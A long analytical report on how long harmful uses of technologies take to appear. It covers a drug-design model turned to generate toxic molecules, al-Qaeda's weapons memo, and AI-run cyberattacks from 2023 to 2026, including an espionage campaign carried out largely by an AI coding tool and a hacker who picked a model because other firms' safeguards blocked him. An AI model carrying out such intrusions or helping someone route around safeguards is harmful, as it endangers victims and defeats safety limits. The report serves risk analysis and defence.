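The company had spent years on software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic, so that its chemists could avoid harmful ones. It also had a generative model that proposes new molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked in 2020 for a talk on how such software could be misused. Ekins and Urbina soon thought of using their model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as probably lethal. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

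The authors wrote that the thought of such misuse "had never previously struck" them, despite the company's work on Ebola and neurotoxins. Evans (2022), who studies science and security at Harvard, concludes that scientists depend on luck to notice new threats. This company noticed one because it happened to be invited to a security conference.

Ekins and Urbina had the capability but didn't think of using it to design poisons until a stranger asked them for a talk. That fits the strict thesis, but their company also had no motive to design poisons. Someone who wanted poisons would have started by asking how to design them. Ekins and Urbina's admission is good evidence that chemists with ordinary aims seldom think about misuse, but much weaker evidence about what would-be attackers have thought of.

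von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubts that the idea was missing even among chemists. On this view, just about anyone who has designed drugs by computer knows that software for avoiding toxicity can also be used to seek it. Von Csefalvay does not cite an earlier description of the idea, however, and the authors knew of no recent paper on such models that discussed the danger. Both sides could be right, because people can know something in principle for years without ever considering it.

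### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Most critics objected that the researchers had produced a list and not a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it was too early to regulate the software, because nobody had yet shown that it could readily help people develop weapons. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil observes that AI had not produced miracle medicines either. A promising molecule still has to be stable, and somebody has to find the raw materials and manufacture it.

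Von Csefalvay adds that no such model can reliably predict whether a molecule is affordable to make, and that a weapon needs many properties besides toxicity. Existing chemical weapons are also deadly enough that hardly anyone needs new ones.

A commenter who designs drugs with such models also questioned the predictions themselves, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that shares the article's title, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The commenter wrote that the models are good at finding molecules similar to known ones but much worse at finding stronger ones, because that takes them outside the range where their predictions are reliable.

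The model proposed known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, which suggests that it had learned something real about toxicity. Proposing known weapons would help an attacker less than proposing new ones, but the only evidence that the new molecules are toxic is the model's own scores.

In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins replied that the team had stopped on purpose. It did not make or test any of the new molecules, or look into whether chemists could make them, because Ekins considered finding known weapons to be enough validation. Ekins also worried that other companies may not stop there, since the industry is under pressure to make and test whatever its AI proposes. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe agreed that once the team had demonstrated a potential threat, it was obliged to go no further.

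This is a good defence of the authors' conduct, but it doesn't resolve the critics' doubts, because nobody should run the experiment that would settle them. The article acknowledges that an attacker would still need some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but a list of untested molecules can't support its claim that AI "dramatically" lowers the technical barriers. It is easier to accept the more modest view of Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, who told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of weapons.

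### Information hazards

Publishing the work also spread the idea. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the risk from detailed information, such as a bomb blueprint, a *data hazard*, and the risk from a general idea, even without details, an *idea hazard*. For a well-prepared developer, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be enough guidance.

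Bostrom's third term, *attention hazard*, covers information that is already public. There are many ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work. If defenders talk mainly about one danger, they shorten that search. The better defenders are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also attract attention, because they suggest the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

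Attention hazards complicate the test for a missing idea, because an old document that sets out a plan does not show that people with a motive ever noticed it. If they never did, the idea was still missing for them, and someone who later draws attention to it may end the delay.

Bostrom classifies these hazards but deliberately does not try to say how common or serious they are. To judge that, we need cases in which an adversary explains where an idea came from, and these are rare.

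### The al-Qaeda memo

Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. On 15 April 1999 he wrote to Mohammed Atef, an al-Qaeda commander, that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept voicing concern about how easy they were to produce. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the message on a computer bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the passage.

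This is almost exactly what Bostrom means by an attention hazard, since biological weapons were no secret in 1999. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a programme the following month. In the Combating Terrorism Center's article, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest that the concern may have come from a television appearance in November 1997, when the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan.

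Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest began earlier. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. According to the Long War Journal (2005), the memo marked the programme's formal start, but a specialist known as Abu Khabab had been working independently before then.

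Six weeks before the memo, a London-based Arabic newspaper reported that bin Laden's followers already had biological weapons (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*). The report relied on confessions by defendants before an Egyptian military court, so it is poor evidence that the weapons existed, but it shows that the subject was in the Arabic press by then. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests another motive, frustration with a nuclear programme that was making no progress.

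The memo is therefore good evidence that one senior leader noticed the American warnings. It cannot show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have overlooked these weapons, particularly after worldwide news coverage of the Tokyo attack. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a natural argument for building it, so he may have overstated how much the warnings influenced him.

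Al-Qaeda noticed biological weapons but did not get far with them either. The programme's budget was $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and had to abandon the laboratory when the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. After two and a half years, al-Qaeda still lacked the materials and practical skill to make these weapons. The warnings may have drawn its leaders' attention to them by making them seem easy to produce, which would explain the tiny budget.

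### Whether to publish

Evaluators and others who look for unnoticed misuses have to decide whether to publish what they find. Defenders can't prepare for a misuse they haven't thought of, but describing it publicly may give attackers the only thing they lack, which is the idea.

Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors took several precautions. The Swiss laboratory that had organised the conference reviewed and approved their text before they submitted it. They left out details of their approach, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins recalls in later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that publication took five months and then happened by accident. The journal released the article before telling the authors, who learned of it from blogs. To make amends, the journal let anyone read the article for free for a month, which presumably brought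 it more readers.

The cuts reduced the data hazard but did not hide the idea, which can be stated in one sentence, and press coverage drew a lot of attention to it. People emailed to ask for the molecules. Ekins refused to share them, and he does not say who asked. The article also reached people who could act on the risk. Ekins and his co-authors briefed the White House science office, and Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The co-authors also proposed safeguards such as waiting lists for access to models and a hotline for reporting misuse.

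Von Csefalvay thought the publicity would do more harm than good, because alarming headlines could lead to rules that hinder medical research but that a determined attacker with scientists and a laboratory would ignore. Evans worries more about existing rules, because they focus on lists of known dangers, and new dangers are most likely to arise where nobody is checking for them. Nothing had prompted the company to think about weapons before the invitation, which supports Evans on that point but does not show that new rules would work. Evans proposes training scientists to consider security throughout their research, which would produce many more people with ideas for misuse and many more decisions about whether to publish those ideas.

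The danger of publishing an idea depends on what else attackers lack. Young and Yung published their ransomware design years before criminals had a good way to collect the money. But if someone had suggested in 2018 that gangs threaten to publish stolen files, the gangs could have started almost at once. It is hard for researchers to judge what attackers lack because they must do so before publishing, usually with little information about the attackers.

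Attackers still need materials, equipment and skill to make toxic molecules, and specialists could easily have thought of the idea themselves, so publishing the general finding without the details was probably justified. Ekins seems less sure. One of the later slides includes the question of whether publication should "have even happened", and he now recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work. That is the best time because, as he and his coauthors wrote in 2022, they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

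### An empty use date

| Use | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing toxic molecules with a drug-discovery model | By 2021, probably earlier | 2020 or 2021 | None known | Unknown |

The capability date is uncertain because nobody had reported trying. Von Csefalvay thinks well-funded groups could have done the same long before. The concept date is when Ekins and Urbina thought of the reversal while preparing their talk. Calling this an operational concept is generous, because they had an idea for designing molecules but no plan for making or using them. By a stricter standard, the concept date would be empty too.

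No attack is known to have followed. Jogalekar (2025) wrote in *The Sarin shortcut* that lone attackers had relied on crude natural poisons for more than two decades, and that there had been no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to make nerve agents. This suggests that a lack of materials and skill holds amateurs back more than a lack of designs does. The absence of documented attempts is weak evidence about governments, which would keep any such work secret.

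## Cyberattacks run by AI, 2023 to 2026

No known attack has involved a drug-design model, but between 2023 and November 2026 attackers used other kinds of AI in nearly 300 reported cyberattacks. At first they mostly used it to help with work they were doing themselves. By the end, some were letting AI systems break into websites unattended. Throughout these years, researchers tested how well AI models could hack, so we can date both the capability and its use to within a few months.

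### What the models could do

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder. In some tests, called "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded at 73 per cent of these exercises, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

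The institute also simulates an attack on a company's network in a test called The Last Ones. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

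Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) that the practice networks had no active defenders. A company that watches its network might have noticed the intruder at any of the 32 steps. The result is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack by itself, but much weaker evidence that the attack would work on a well-guarded target. A success rate of 3 in 10 would still be a threat, because an attacker can try again or move on to another company.

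### What attackers did

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website by the security writer Daniel Miessler, collects published reports of attacks in which someone used AI or credibly seems to have.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

In the other 197 cases, the AI only assisted a person. Many of the early ones were frauds rather than break-ins, such as a fake video call in January 2024 that targeted the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. Of the 92 attacks in which AI carried out at least part of the attack itself, the site classes 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as run by the AI on its own.

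The site also grades the evidence, and counts 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attacker used AI and has evidence for it. Another 110 are "strong", which usually means that a security firm inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected, sometimes because the attacker made the claim. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

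According to the site, these are counts of reports, so some of the growth must come from more people looking for AI and writing about it. That does not so easily explain why the share of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose from zero in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2026. More attention would by itself produce that rise only if journalists and security firms were much keener to publicise autonomous attacks than ordinary ones. They may well have been, but probably not by enough to account for all of it.

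The record is also likely to miss the most capable attackers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six kinds of evidence and finds that the clearest comes from AI companies' own logs, which show exactly what a user asked a model to do. But companies choose what to publish, and their logs don't cover models that people download and run on their own machines. Victims often stay silent too, and the article cites an estimate that only 15 per cent of cybercrime is reported to the police.

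### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic discovered the best-known case through its own logs. In November 2025, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how attackers had misused Claude Code, the company's AI tool for programmers. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news article on the disclosure, reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and that AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

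People set the campaign's aims. The AI then looked for weaknesses, broke in, moved through the victims' networks and gathered data, deciding for itself what to try next. A person directed the final step of taking the data away. Some reporters thought Anthropic had overstated the AI's independence, and according to one headline in the AI Incident Database, the campaign "still required a ton of human work".

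Both descriptions could be accurate. It isn't obvious how to measure 80 or 90 per cent of an intrusion, and people still made the most important decisions. But if AI does most of the routine work, the same number of spies can attack many more organisations at once, which is an effective use of AI even if none of the attacks is fully automatic.

### From assistants to unattended attacks

Some other attackers took longer to follow. Early in 2026, Google still described them as "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to take actions instead of only answering questions. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

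Several reports from 2026 describe small operations. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a hacker used Claude to steal government records, although the Mexican authorities denied that there was a breach. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes attacks on more than 1,200 sites and says some of the successful break-ins cost about $50. In November, The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reported that a single attacker had also collected data from organisations in three countries.

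In September Google described a criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that operations of this speed and size had usually required a larger group with more money. Google said at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

Two months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a system it named exploit_agent, which attacked websites through flaws that software makers had only just fixed, presumably before many site owners had installed the fix. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) adds that the stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not attribute the attacks to a group or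 state.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as run by AI from end to end. Google's quoted claim is a little narrower. It says that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with no person taking part. This covers finding a way in and using it, but not necessarily everything the attackers did afterwards. Someone also had to set the system up, and one of the comments has instructions for that person on where to enter the access keys.

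Google learned of the system because its operator had left it on an exposed server. A more careful attacker could have run a similar system months earlier without anyone knowing, so November 2026 is only the latest plausible date for the first such attack. For now, such systems are easier to detect than a skilled human attacker because they leave many traces.

### Known techniques in a new arrangement

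*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked for new methods among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions it listed fitted existing categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds used it to write malicious software, and a similar share used it to disguise code so that security tools would not detect it. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years earlier, such a range might have been a sign of a well-funded and experienced group. For most attackers, then, AI made familiar work quicker and enabled them to do more of it.

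The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk, and fewer than several that they rated as low risk. But it got a risk score of 100 out of 100 because it had set up an AI agent to link the techniques together and carry them out, which the catalogue doesn't list as a technique.

The finding that every action was familiar is not conclusive. Guru and colleagues worked from a summary of each account's activity and sorted the actions into existing categories, so they could have put an unusual technique in the nearest category. They also chose accounts with plenty of detail, and could include only people who used Claude and got caught. Even so, they found no obvious new technique in thousands of observations, which suggests that new techniques were at least rare.

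Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase. The scores measure how worrying a case is, and the researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack would succeed.

### Better models or a better idea?

Set side by side, the two tracks run closely together.

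| Date | What models could do in tests | What attackers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No model completes an expert exercise | AI assists people in 27 reported attacks |
| April 2025 | Expert exercises come within reach | |
| November 2025 | | Anthropic discloses the espionage campaign |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | |
| May 2026 | A newer version finishes it in 6 of 10 | Google describes use on an industrial scale |
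| September 2026 | | A criminal plans and runs a mass theft in under six hours |
| November 2026 | | Google reports break-ins with no human involved |

Attackers could hardly have done this in 2024, whatever ideas they had, because an agent that fails at every difficult step cannot get through a network, however cleverly someone has connected it to other tools. The AI Security Institute's test also suggests this, since Mythos Preview got much further than the older Opus 4.6 on the same 32 steps.

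One failed attack also supports this. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker who tried to have DeepSeek's model run attacks by itself, having chosen it because other companies' safeguards blocked such requests. The AI could not get past the targets' login systems, and the hacker then broke into organisations by hand. The hacker had the motive, the skill and the idea of letting an AI run the attack, so the attempt probably failed because the model was not good enough. This is only one case, though, and the attack might have worked with a better set-up.

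However, the 2025 espionage campaign used a weaker model than the ones that later passed the simulated attack. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three months after disclosing the campaign, and even that model completed only half of the simulation's steps on average. The attackers' model would almost certainly have failed to finish the simulation on its own. The attackers made up for this by directing the model themselves and connecting it to security-testing tools that anyone can download.

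Many other people had the same opportunity. Four fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's analysis used Claude Code, and the testing tools were free, but hardly any of these people had the AI run an operation. The rest seem not to have thought of it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* summarises a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' online discussions from January to July 2025, which found that most of the criminals doubted AI was much use for attacks at all.

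But the scepticism may have been fair, given the models criminals had tried. Many of the people whose accounts were banned may also have had no reason to run a long operation, since selling malicious software doesn't require one. And a state-sponsored group probably had more time and engineers than they did to spend on getting an unreliable agent to work.

How quickly other attackers copied the method is a better test. If they had lacked only the idea, many should have copied it within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but that does not seem to have happened. Guru and colleagues found that the most common techniques barely changed between the first and second halves of the year they studied, which ended four months after the announcement. Google was still describing early interest in agents at about that time. AI-run attacks became common later in 2026, when the models were better.

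Ready-made software also made the method easier to use. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 freely available frameworks for hacking with AI agents, many of which security professionals can use to test their own systems. By November 2026, 26 groups had used 14 of them in real attacks. An attacker who downloads one gets both the idea and much of the engineering, so the spread of these frameworks cannot show whether attackers had previously lacked the idea or the engineering.

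The broad idea is older than any of these attacks. The institute was testing models for hacking skills in 2023, and whoever built a 32-step attack for an AI to attempt must have imagined an attacker using AI in the same way. In 2025 the spies added a version that worked with the models of the time. Most of the change between 2024 and 2026 came from better models, but the new arrangement explains why some attackers got so much more than others out of the same model.

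### Toner's adaptation buffer

If better models determine how soon dangerous uses appear, defenders have some warning, because new capabilities usually appear first in a few expensive models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before those capabilities spread an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it.

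Toner argues that trying to keep a dangerous AI ability out of everyone's hands for good would become more intrusive and less effective over time. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but reproducing any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that once required a world-class computing centre may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, so that inspectors eventually have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

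A temporary delay is more realistic. Companies can extend the buffer by postponing the wide release of a capability, and researchers can make it start sooner by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner suggests that governments use the time to train the operators of power grids and similar systems, encourage new defensive tools and plan for recovery from a major attack.

For hacking, the buffer is probably months long. Mosk cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which the two leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. They were further behind Mythos Preview. On an American government test of writing code to exploit software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*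 reports that some sceptics see GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and point out that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. The danger might have been exaggerated, but OpenAI's safeguards might also have worked, or attackers might have needed more time.

A buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, whether or not anyone misuses it, while a lag ends with the first effective use. Attackers can act before the buffer ends if they get access to an advanced model, as the spies did with Claude Code in 2025. They may also not act until long after it ends, if they lack an idea or a complement.

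Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. She also says someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would be a new operational concept in this report's terms, and it would leave no buffer, because everyone would have the models before anyone knew what they could do.

### What defenders did with the time

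In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders time to prepare. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

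Mosk studied whether this helped. Software makers publish most of the flaws they fix in a common international register, so he could count them by company and month. He compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules had barred from all its models since before the programme began. The comparison runs from six months before the launch to six months after it, and uses this equation:

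log(1 + flaws disclosed) = company effect + month effect + β × access to the model

The company effect accounts for some firms always disclosing more than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect everyone. After these adjustments, β is the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, an increase of about 120 per cent. A typical member had been disclosing 29 flaws a month and now disclosed about 36 more. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even faster, to about two and a half times the earlier number.

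Mosk also checked for other explanations. Before the launch, the members' disclosures had not been rising faster than the Chinese firms', and Mosk found no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier. The extra flaws were mostly recent finds, so the members did not seem to be clearing a backlog. Flaws credited to the members' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

But Chinese firms are smaller, follow different disclosure rules and have other AI tools. When Mosk instead compared the members with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was about 40 per cent, with less certainty. That comparison ends in May, after which some of the 26 firms may have got access themselves, so it leaves out the months when the members' disclosures were highest. The true effect may well have been smaller than a doubling, but it was probably not zero.

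Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them before attackers use them. Mosk found no sign that the members had become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. Across all the members, the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure was about 6.5 a month both before and after the launch. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, relative to the Chinese firms, because the total number of disclosed flaws grew. If attackers use 2 flaws out of 100, and a company then discloses another 100 that nobody is using, the share halves but attackers are still using 2 flaws.

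The additional disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers, although this was a real danger because attackers can learn from each fix where a flaw was. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. It may be too early to see the benefit, because attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before the launch. Meanwhile, attackers were finding more flaws elsewhere. Google counted 22 in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

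Mosk's data also stop when a company publishes a fix, so they do not show whether customers installed it. The system that Google found in November exploited flaws that already had fixes. Glasswing gave some of the best-defended companies in the world time to prepare, but a small media company or a school could do little with that time except install updates promptly. Even Glasswing's members may have found more flaws than they could handle. Anthropic reported that within a month its partners had identified over 10,000 serious flaws, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

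### Dating AI-run attacks

| Use | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work of an intrusion that people direct | About April 2025 | 2025 at the latest | November 2025 at the latest | Up to 7 months |
| AI finds flaws and breaks in with no human involved | About April 2026 | November 2025 at the latest | November 2026 at the latest | About 7 months (−5 + 12) |

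The capability dates come from tests, which only roughly show when a real attack became possible. Attacking websites through known flaws is easier than taking over a company's network, so a model weaker than Mythos Preview might have managed the website attacks in 2025. If so, the lag for unattended attacks was longer than seven months. The concept date for these attacks is when Anthropic made the spies' method public, though other people had probably already thought of something similar.

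Models could not yet run cyberattacks in 2024, so the lack of such attacks that year was not a lag. After that, attackers had nearly everything they needed. Spies and criminals were already breaking into networks for a living, the ordinary tools were free, and ransomware gangs knew how to get paid. Not having thought of the idea may explain some of the months in 2025 when many people had a capable model but few are known to have let it do the attack work. The models' own limits explain most of the rest of the delay.

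## What the cases share, where they differ, and what AI changes

The six cases cover ten uses of a technology, and all but one of them have happened.

| Use | Actor | Capability date | Concept date | Use date | Lag | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drive in factories | Firms | 1885 | 1895 | 1901 (common in the 1920s) | 16 years (about 40) | Missing complements, after up to ten years without the idea |
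| Tanks that drive deep behind the front | Armies | About 1927 | 1918 | 1940 | 13 years | Organisation |
| Massed carrier strikes | Navies | About 1936 | 1921 | 1941 | 5 years | Organisation, and waiting for a war |
| Suicide bombing as a campaign | Militant groups | By about 1900 | By about 1900 | 1983 | More than 80 years | Motive |
| Hijacked airliners as weapons | Militant group | About 1970 | 1996 | 2001 | 31 years | Motive |
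| Extortion by encrypting files | Criminals | 1996 | 1996 | 2013 | 17 years | Missing complements |
| Extortion by threatening to publish files | Criminals | About 2016 | 2019 | 2019 | About 3 years | Missing idea |
| Toxic molecules from a drug-design model | Company researchers, who stopped at the idea | By 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | None known | Unknown | Missing complements |
| AI does most of an intrusion | State-sponsored group | About April 2025 | 2025 at the latest | November 2025 at the latest | Up to 7 months | Limits of the models, perhaps a missing idea |
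| AI breaks in with no human involved | Unidentified attacker | About April 2026 | November 2025 at the latest | November 2026 at the latest | About 7 months | Limits of the models |

### Patterns in the lags

Long lags mostly occur where a technology depends on something that is not yet available, or where its user is a large organisation. Factories waited for cheap power and suitable machine tools, and criminals waited for a way to take payments that the authorities could not easily reverse. The link with large organisations is clearest in the time from concept to use, which was about 20 years for both tanks and carriers. The whole lag for carriers was only five years because it is counted from when the aircraft became available, fifteen years after officers had the idea.

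Small groups were often much quicker. Al-Qaeda took five years to get from concept to use. Gangs began threatening to publish stolen files almost as soon as one gang thought of it. The first known unattended AI attack extended a method that Anthropic had described a year earlier.

Small groups are quick when they already want the result and have nearly everything they need, but otherwise they can be slow. Suicide bombing has the longest lag in the table, even though small groups could have used it decades earlier. Anyone who wanted to extort money by encrypting files had to wait 17 years for a complement, nearly as long as armies took to reorganise.

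Uses that others can copy on sight have also spread at different speeds. Threats to publish stolen files spread among gangs in under three years. Only about fourteen groups had adopted suicide bombing by the end of 2001, eighteen years after the Beirut bombing, although anyone could follow such attacks on the news.

"Small" is also a crude label. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Al-Qaeda and a ransomware gang are both small compared with an army, but al-Qaeda could spend more than two years preparing one attack that would earn it no money.

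The three shortest lags all involve software and began after 2015. With so few cases, we can't tell how much the size of the group, software, and the period each contributed to the speed.

### How often the idea was missing

A missing idea was the main cause of delay in one of the nine uses that happened, the threat to publish stolen files. Motive also played some part in that delay.

Missing ideas contributed to perhaps four other delays. They may account for up to ten of the sixteen years before the first successful electric factories, a few years of al-Qaeda's planning, and some months in 2025 when many people had a capable AI model but few let it run an attack. In 1921 the US Navy had the broad idea of using several carriers together, but it lacked detailed methods until 1943. The drug-design company plainly lacked the idea until somebody asked it to give a talk, but no attack followed,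 so its case cannot show whether attackers were waiting for an idea.

Counting years instead of cases favours the strict thesis more, because it attributes all the time from capability to concept to a missing idea. Of about 170 years of delay, 39, or a little under a quarter, passed before anyone had the concept. Of those 39 years, 26 came before Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's proposal to use airliners, when hardly anyone was looking for such a method. The share is also very sensitive to the choice of cases. Suicide bombing makes up about half of the total delay, and leaving it out raises the share to 45 per cent.

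### What the list leaves out

All ten uses are in the table because somebody eventually thought of them. A harmful use that nobody has thought of leaves no record, so the table understates how often people miss a harmful use and how long they take to think of it.

An invented example gives a sense of how large the error could be. Suppose that many capabilities appear at once, each with one harmful use, and that every year there is a probability *p* that somebody thinks of any given use. Then

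share of uses found after *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5 per cent, the average wait for an idea is 20 years. A historian who looks back after 30 years will find 79 per cent of the uses, and the average wait for those will be about 12 years, because the slowest ideas have not turned up yet. After two years, a historian will find about 10 per cent of the uses, with an average wait of a year and a half.

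Anyone studying AI misuse in December 2026 is much closer to the historian who looks back after two years. Models have been able to do most of an intrusion only since about April 2025, so no lag in using that capability can yet exceed twenty months. The two seven-month lags may be the quickest of many, so they do not show that lags in general have fallen to months.

Catalogues of past attacks have the same limitation. Zhang points out that frameworks such as MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques, are organised around behaviour already observed. They help defenders recognise known methods, but they cannot show how many methods nobody has tried.

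Another kind of selection has the opposite effect, making the typical lag look longer than it is. Economists study factory electrification because productivity took so long to rise, and hardly anyone writes the history of a use that people found in the first week. It is hard to say which error is bigger, but for recent AI capabilities the missing slow cases probably matter more, since they have had so little time to appear.

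### Dates set with hindsight

We set each capability date in hindsight, by looking for the first year when everything the use needed was available. People at the time did not know what to look for. If we set the date too early, the lag looks longer and all the extra years fall before the concept, which makes good ideas look scarcer than they were.

For the airliner attacks, the wait for the concept was 26 years if measured from 1970, but three years if measured from 1993, when Mohammed began thinking about attacking the United States.

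The lag estimate for carriers is sensitive in a different way. If the carriers in the 1929 Panama exercise were already good enough, the lag is twelve years, not five. The concept dates from 1921, so in either case the idea came well before adequate carriers.

The capability dates for AI depend less on hindsight, because researchers set them by testing models at the time. The dates could still be too early, because the practice networks had no active defenders, or too late, because real attackers may have picked easier targets. Where the models' limits best explain a delay, part of the apparent lag was probably time when the models were not yet good enough for real targets.

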